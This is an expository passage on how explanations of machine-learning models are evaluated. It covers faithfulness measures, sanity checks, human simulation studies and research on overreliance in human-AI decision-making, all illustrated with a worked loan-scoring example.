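An evaluator can also create data with known features that determine the right label, train a model on it, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with those features. This avoids strange inputs and retraining. But it assumes the model learned to use the intended features, and Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

For instance, an evaluator might invent 10,000 borrowers whose defaults depend only on missed payments, but who also tend to be new in their jobs if they have missed payments. A model could then predict many of the defaults from years in job alone. The test would mark an explanation that named years in job as wrong, even though it was faithful to the model, and would pass one that named missed payments, which the model doesn't use.

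If researchers also write the model by hand, as with the loan formula, they know what it uses. Baer and colleagues did this when they tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict a system's output. But hand-written models tend to be much simpler than the ones people need explained, and a method that works on a formula that adds up three features may fail on a large network.

### Randomising the model

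Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a check that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They took a trained image classifier, replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanation each time. An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change. They also trained models on randomly shuffled labels and compared their explanations with those from models trained on the correct labels.

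Plain gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed under both treatments, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed when the weights were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model, and they look convincing because objects have edges. For two other methods, a bird was still visible in the picture after much of the network was random, but the positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

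Suppose a method for explaining the loan model ignores the weights and just lists how far each of the applicant's values is from the average: −1 for income, +0.5 for missed payments and −3 for years in job. If someone replaces the weights 4, −10 and 2 with 1, −3 and 7, the true attributions change from −4, −5 and −6 to −1, −1.5 and −21. The method's list stays the same, so it fails the check. But a method that gave every true attribution the wrong sign would pass, because its output would change with the weights.

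Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

### When explanations contradict each other

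Different explanation methods can give opposite accounts of the same model. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 methods to models that process scanned documents using both the text and the image of the page. For one model that sorts documents into types such as letters and budgets, it counted how many of the top 10% of features came from each kind of input. With a method based on the model's attention weights, up to 80% of these features came from the image. With integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one, most came from the text. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses the documents' text or only their layout could therefore get either answer, depending on the method.

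Such conflicts are common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which several standard methods gave substantially different attributions for the same model, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in the features it leaves out and how it treats features that affect the output jointly. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that settings within a single method also matter. Changing the reference point was enough to make the loan applicant's income count for them instead of against them. So before deciding which of two explanations is wrong, an evaluator should check whether they make the same comparison.

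### How far the measures agree

If the faithfulness measures agreed with each other, they could settle these conflicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One of the three is infidelity, which tests how well the attributions predict the effect of a change:

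Infidelity = average of [ φ · I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

Here φ is the list of attributions, s(x) is the model's score for the input x, and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. Lower infidelity is better. Two possible explanations of the loan refusal are the weights (4, −10, 2) and the Shapley attributions (−4, −5, −6). Subtracting 10,000 from income lowers the score by 4. The weights predict this and every other change correctly, so their infidelity is 0. The attributions predict a rise of 4, for a squared error of 64. But the attributions do better in the deletion test with averages. Ranking the features by the size of their attributions gives scores of 6, 12, 17, 21, which rise faster than the 6, 11, 15, 21 from ranking them by the size of their weights. Both explanations are correct, but the weights describe the effect of changing a feature, while the attributions describe the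 gap to the average applicant.

The other two measures are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output drops without the named features, and sufficiency, which is how much it drops with only those features. For example, a lender might give 6 points for having a salary or a guarantor, with nothing extra for both, and 4 points for a clean payment record. An applicant with all three scores 10. Removing the salary leaves the score at 10, and keeping only the salary lowers it to 6. Removing the clean record lowers the score to 6, and keeping only the record lowers it to 4. The explanation that names the record therefore does better on comprehensiveness, and the one that names the salary does better on sufficiency.

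Evidence on how well these measures agree in practice is mixed. Saifullah and colleagues compared how their measures ranked explanation methods across eight datasets and four models. Several measures agreed strongly, including sufficiency and a version of the deletion test, but infidelity and a measure called monotonicity correlated with none of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did find a correlation with infidelity. It scores explanations by how well a predictor built from them reproduces the model's output. Over 1,040 comparisons, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with another established measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sarpong and Commey cite older work in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Even when measures agree, they may all be wrong,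 since measures that rely on replacing features and observing the output can share the same faults.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must choose a measure based on what the explanation is supposed to tell people, and justify that choice. Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant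 no reason to check that entry for errors.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open, but they favour comparing refused applicants with someone who only just qualified. By that standard, the average loan applicant is a poor reference for a refusal letter, because their 21 points are far above the cutoff of 10.

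### Stability

An explanation method is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. Evaluators test this by altering the input slightly and measuring how much the explanation changes. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses both a stability measure and infidelity because they capture different properties.

The method that only lists distances from the average is very stable. If the applicant earned 31,000 instead of 30,000, the list would change from −1, +0.5, −3 to −0.9, +0.5, −3. But the list makes missed payments look like the least important feature when they are the second most important to the model, and it would still do so if the lender multiplied the penalty for them by ten. Likewise, an edge detector is stable because similar pictures have similar edges.

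A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a lender deducts 10 points from everyone with less than two years in their job, applicants with 23 and 25 months need different explanations, and a method that gave them similar ones would misdescribe the rule. Low stability is a reason to check whether the model's output jumps at that point.

### What a pass allows an evaluator to claim

A low score on one of these tests doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* separates two cases: the attributions may be poor, or the features may interact so strongly that no list of separate attributions could reproduce the model.

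A good score supports a claim only about the comparison tested. Suppose a lender with a more complicated model tests 1,000 refused applicants, and in 900 cases replacing the top-ranked feature with its average raises the score more than replacing a randomly chosen one. The lender can say that for applicants like these, the top-ranked feature usually held the score down more than a random feature did, relative to the average. The result doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is right, that the same holds for approved applicants, or that it will hold after the model is retrained. If the result holds with a second plausible replacement value, the lender can partly relax the qualification about averages. If the method also passes the randomisation check, the lender can add that its explanations depend on what the model learned.

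## Testing whether people understand the model better

An attribution can pass every faithfulness test and still confuse its reader. Researchers often test whether people learn anything from an explanation by asking them to predict what the model will do. *CoAX* (2026), which simulates how people reason with attributions, treats this kind of understanding as a prerequisite for working effectively with an AI system.

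### Forward simulation

Suppose the lender wants to know whether attributions help new loan officers understand its model. It randomly splits 100 officers into two groups. Both groups study the same 20 applications with the model's decisions, but only one group also sees the attributions. Both groups then get 20 new applications, without decisions or attributions, and predict whether the model will approve or refuse each one. If the officers who saw attributions get 75% right and the others get 65%, the attributions improved accuracy by an estimated 10 percentage points. Without the second group, the lender might credit the attributions with the whole 75%, even though officers reach 65% by studying the decisions alone.

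If the model is usually right, officers can predict its decisions well by judging the applicants themselves, without considering the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by choosing test cases on which the model was right half the time, so anyone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, express the gain as a ratio:

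Utility-K = (accuracy after training on K examples with explanations) / (accuracy after training on the same examples without them)

For the loan officers, this ratio is 75/65, or about 1.15. A value of 1 would mean that the attributions made no difference. Colin and colleagues worked with images and added a third group, who saw heat-maps that highlighted whatever was visually striking in each picture, regardless of the model. If that group had improved as much as the others, the benefit would have come from looking at the pictures more carefully.

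An evaluator also has to decide whether people can see the explanation during the test. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the outputs of models that classified wines and mushrooms. Some participants received a list of weights, much like the loan formula, some a decision tree (a branching series of rules), and some both. People found the rules harder to recall than to read, and they predicted less accurately when they had to rely on memory. The weights didn't have this problem. A study that keeps the explanation on the screen could therefore overrate rules that people won't remember afterwards.

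### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, people predict how a change to the input would affect the model's output. Hase and Bansal showed participants a case, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then asked what the model would do with an altered version of the case. For example, a loan officer might see the refused applicant's attributions and predict whether the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had spent two more years in the job. (It would have, because the score rises from 6 to 10.) In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people name the change themselves, but Hase and Bansal considered predictions easier to collect on a large scale.

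This test can expose a misunderstanding that forward simulation misses. For example, an officer may believe that the model refuses everyone with less than three years in their job. The officer correctly predicts that the model will refuse the applicant, who has two years. But when asked what the model would do if the applicant earned 40,000, the officer still predicts a refusal, while the model approves.

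Counterfactual questions also tend to be harder. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that participants were less accurate at choosing one feature and changing it to get a different output than at forward simulation, and they attribute this to having to reason backwards from the result. The weights helped most with the wine data, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the rules helped most with the mushroom data, where they did not.

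### Explanations that give away the answer

If people see an explanation of the case they have to predict, it may reveal the model's decision. An officer who reads "We declined your application because you recently missed a payment" will predict a refusal without learning anything about the model. Attributions can also reveal the decision. The refused applicant's attributions total −15, and adding that to the average score of 21 gives 6, which is below the approval line.

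Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. In their own forward test, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, people saw the model's output and the explanation for the original case, then predicted the output for an altered version. The output changed for only half of the altered cases.

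Separating the cases is less practical when the explanation is a written rationale for one particular output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for this situation. A simulator, which can be a person or a program, predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the input and the explanation together, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The score is then

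LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

where the gain is the accuracy with input and explanation minus the accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 90 of 100 refusal and approval letters leak the decision. On those 90, the letters raise accuracy in predicting the decision from 60% to 100%, and on the other 10 it stays at 50%. The average gain across all 100 letters is 36 points, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is ½ × (40 + 0) = 20 points, because LAS weights the two groups equally.

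Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a flaw in itself, since people's own explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. But *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that very frequent leakage may keep the correction from working. If 97 of the 100 letters leak, only three remain in the other group, and one more correct prediction among those three raises the score by almost 17 points.

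The simulator in that work was a language model, which can get through far more cases than human participants can. Two experiments with people checked whether it was a reasonable substitute. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare language models' own rationales with attributions put into words. Such tests are a quick way to discard rationales that contain nothing useful, but a program may pick up clues that people would miss.

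### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both models.

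| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, a feature attribution | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor, a rule that usually guarantees the output | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| A similar case (prototype) | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Step-by-step edits that reverse the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
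| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains exceed their margins of error: LIME on the personal records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. At this level of confidence, we would expect about one of the 20 to do so by chance even if no explanation worked. But the margins are so wide that several of the other explanations could have raised accuracy by 10 points or more without the study detecting it.

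The order of the phases could also affect the results. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it may come from the students studying the same examples a second time. Colin and colleagues warn that learning effects can heavily bias a study in which people always work without explanations first, so they assigned different people to each condition.

One item from the counterfactual test suggests why some explanations failed. The model had rated a review as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with a few other changes, and the model rated it as negative. The explanation didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so it couldn't help anyone predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to that item were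 correct.

### Do more faithful explanations help more?

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods in three experiments with 1,150 online participants in total. In each experiment, about 30 people tried each method over three rounds, each with 5 training images and 7 test images. Participants saw the explanations only during training.

The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. By the last round, people trained without explanations predicted 62.9% of its outputs, and people trained with GradCAM heat-maps predicted 84.1%. The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to distinguish, and three methods helped, though less than in the first. The third used photographs of two species of fox, half of them misclassified, and no method helped. Heat-maps made from plain gradients had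 a utility of only 1.06 on the huskies but tied for the best score, 1.13, on the leaves. The heat-maps made without using the model scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three experiments, so closer attention to the pictures doesn't explain the gains.

Faithfulness didn't explain the results either. Colin and colleagues scored every method on the deletion test and found no clear link between the scores and how well people predicted the model's output. On the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat-maps were the wrong kind of explanation for the foxes. A heat-map can show that the classifier uses the ears, but not whether it is detecting pointed or rounded ones, and the two species looked alike in the regions the heat-maps highlighted.

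Faithfulness may still matter despite these results. The deletion test has faults of its own, and Baer and colleagues point out that attribution methods differ in more than faithfulness. One may produce a few sharp spots and another a diffuse cloud, and people may find the spots easier to read. Baer and colleagues therefore kept the appearance of the explanations constant and varied only how correct they were.

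Two hundred people recruited online saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. In fact, a program had generated each curve by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a random wiggly line. The peak or valley took up 15% of the curve's length and could appear anywhere. Since the random line had similar bumps, people needed the heat-map to know where to look. The heat-map marked the place without showing whether the curve went up or down there, so it didn't reveal the class.

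Each participant saw heat-maps of only one level of correctness. For a quarter of the participants, the highlighted region matched the true one completely. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true region. Everyone predicted the class of 20 training curves and was told the right answer after each, then predicted the class of 20 test curves without feedback. The heat-maps stayed visible throughout. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

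| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Compared with full overlap, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points (two more mistakes in 20). They took this to suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

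The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Someone choosing between two fairly faithful explanation methods can't tell from this study whether the difference matters to users.

Participants' scores were also more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct heat-maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening by guessing. Many of the others stayed near 50%, so the mean of 69% alone would describe few of the participants. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heat-maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

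Every group in the study received some kind of heat-map, so the study can't show whether the people at 70% and 55% would have done better without one. It also can't show whether the shifted heat-maps misled people or just didn't help.

### Predicting well and describing the wrong rule

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the outputs with fully correct heat-maps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 reported no pattern. Conversely, at 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly reached 80% accuracy.

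The question may partly explain this. People can recognise a shape without being able to put it into words, and a short answer that mentions "peaks" may count as correct even if the person understands little. But some people may also have learned to use the heat-maps without accurately understanding how the AI decided. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. High accuracy is good evidence that people can predict the model's decisions on cases like those in the test. If a lender wants its officers to explain refusals to customers, it should also ask them to state the reasons and check those against the model.

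Low accuracy is also ambiguous. When describing the rule, 23 of the 200 participants mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath, so they may not have understood what the heat-map was for. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned when it was time to make predictions. In both cases, clearer instructions or a reference sheet might help more than a different explanation method.

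Asking people whether they understand the model is no substitute for testing them. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally improve people's sense of understanding, but have mixed effects on measured understanding. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants with fully correct heat-maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those whose heat-maps had 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heat-maps were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise. Even with fully correct heat-maps, ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who predicted well.

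Hase and Bansal had also found no evidence that ratings predict success. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on their seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Users usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so they can't tell whether their confidence in it is justified.

### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

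People may also understand a model well enough to predict it without noticing when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, half could see the formula and half saw only the model's predictions. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

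In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although nearly everyone would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people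 who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they encountered the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the formula without this message once again corrected the model less than those who saw only the predictions, but people who saw the formula with the message did about as well.

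## Testing whether people make better decisions

A loan officer who can predict the model's output still has to decide when to overrule it. The lender can test this on 100 loans that it granted before it had the model, because it knows which of those borrowers repaid. For each loan, an officer says whether the borrower repaid, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Suppose the results are as follows:

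| Officer's first answer | AI's answer | Loans | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 (the officer switches) |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 (the officer holds firm) |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

### Complementary performance

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice. Here it is 78%. The officer alone was right about 60 loans, so the advice helped a lot. But the AI alone was right about 80, so the lender would have done slightly better by always following it.

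Complementary performance means the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. This officer and this AI could have achieved it, since at least one of them was right on 90 of the loans. They fell short because the officer gave up too many right answers.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this standard to earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. It lists eight results, on tasks that include predicting loan defaults and house prices, and in all of them the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

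A lender that must keep a person in charge can't choose the AI alone, so it may accept a team that falls short of this standard. It still needs to compare officers who see the AI's answer and an explanation with officers who see only the answer, to find out whether the explanation helped.

### Measuring reliance

Team accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes people make. Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how well people avoid each with a ratio:

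Relative AI reliance = (times the person switches to the AI's right answer) / (cases with the person first wrong and the AI right) = 24 / 30 = 0.8

Relative self-reliance = (times the person keeps their own right answer) / (cases with the person first right and the AI wrong) = 4 / 10 = 0.4

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the AI gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 loans on which the officer and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the officer was relying on.

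If the officer never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the ratios determine team accuracy:

Team accuracy (%) = 50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance = 50 + 24 + 4 = 78

For the officer to beat the AI's 80%, relative self-reliance has to exceed 3 × (1 − relative AI reliance). With a relative AI reliance of 0.8, the threshold is 0.6, so the officer would have to stick with their own decision on at least 7 of the 10 loans instead of 4.

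Now suppose the lender adds attributions, and they only make the officer more inclined to agree with the AI. The officer switches to the AI's answer on 27 of the 30 loans where the AI is right, and keeps their own answer on only 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. Accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, although the officer has become worse at resisting wrong advice. If there had been 20 loans of each kind, the same change in the ratios would have left accuracy unchanged at 74%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how good the AI is compared with the person, so a study should report both ratios and the number of cases behind each.

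*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance and found no agreed method. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older one that counts all the wrong advice people accept, even when they would have made the same mistake alone. The review's appendix has a third definition, which divides by all the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The loan results give very different figures under the three definitions.

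| What the evaluator divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 16 / 20 = 80% | 6 / 80 = 7.5% |
| Wrong or right advice that the officer first disagreed with | 6 / 10 = 60% | 6 / 30 = 20% |
| All first disagreements | 6 / 40 = 15% | 6 / 40 = 15% |

One paper could report 15% overreliance and another 80% for identical behaviour. The 80% includes ten loans that the officer had judged wrongly from the start, so the AI didn't mislead the officer about them, although it failed to correct those mistakes.

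Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because it may change how people treat the AI's advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, the harm from showing the formula disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates first. In practice an officer would probably see the application and the AI's answer together, so a study that asks for a first answer can separate the kinds of mistake but may not reproduce how people behave without one.

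### Explanations that make people agree

To test fairly whether explanations produce complementary performance, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition.

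Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported an answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants earned money for each right answer, with a bonus for accuracy above what they would get on the reviews by always agreeing with the AI.

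| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the words supporting the AI's answer | 88% |

Teams of people and AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve on showing just the AI's confidence score in any of them. The confidence score was already informative, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the beer reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident.

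The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Since the AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly, a small gain on those could cancel a larger loss on the other eight. Bansal and colleagues give an example of how an explanation might mislead someone. If a review opens with praise but ends with criticism, and the AI highlights the praise, a participant may stop reading before the end.

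They tried to counter this by also highlighting words for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers didn't significantly improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of those who saw the researcher's phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

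The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues got a more favourable result with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Everyone answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, and about half also saw which words had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews per person so that half the advice was wrong.

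| | AI's answer only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Relative AI reliance rose by 9 points (p = 0.05), while the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. The study was too small to rule out that people were simply following the AI more often. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that they weren't, because that would have significantly lowered self-reliance. But the test statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in self-reliance of roughly −10 to +5 points, so self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

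Explanations that present similar cases can involve the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval). But relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, so either effect could be trivial or very large.

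Larger collections of studies don't show a general benefit from explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Guo and colleagues, about half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found that these did not significantly improve decisions. A designer can't tell from this average whether explanations never matter or whether they help in some tasks and harm in others. In Raees and Papangelis's smaller review, which also covers other ways of influencing reliance, seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect.

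### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can make people agree with a wrong answer, possibly because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people also weigh whether checking is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

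The test used mazes in which people had to find which of four exits was connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes, and half of them saw the highlighted path. The path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive, because the interval around the estimated reduction included zero. In the largest mazes, with 50 × 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Accuracy matters too because someone who rejects a wrong exit still has to find the right one.

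Further studies varied the effort and the reward:

- Some people received the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a line. They overrelied more than people who saw the line, and no less than people who got no explanation.
- When the AI coloured the rest of its path blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people were in that condition.
- Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per solved maze reduced overreliance, with or without the highlighted path.
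- People were willing to give up more pay for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

A larger bonus gives people more reason to check the AI's answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who never checks solves 80% of the mazes, while someone who checks every answer and always ends up with the right exit solves all of them. With a bonus of 50 cents per maze, checking earns an average of 10 cents more per maze. With a bonus of 1 cent, it earns 0.2 cents more, and few people would trace a path through 2,500 squares for that amount.

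These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test. Every explanation was accurate and contained everything a person needed to check the answer. The researchers also recruited the group that got written directions after the first study had ended and compared it with participants from that study, so differences between the two groups could have contributed to the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to high-stakes decisions, or to explanations that give only a rough idea of what influenced a model.

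*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help when they let people verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path does this, but the loan attributions of −4, −5 and −6 don't. They explain why the model gave the applicant a score of 6, but they don't help people check whether the applicant would repay.

The lender might do better with a different task. Suppose an AI reads 40 pages of bank statements and reports that the applicant missed a payment in March. If it also highlights the entry, the officer can check the claim in a few seconds instead of reading all 40 pages. The officer may find that the payment was only a day late, or that it belongs to someone else's account. The explanation is useful here because the answer is hard to find but easy to check.

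### Written explanations

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which written explanations supporting the AI's answer led people to rely on the AI too much. People tended to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because encouraging agreement could then correct underreliance.

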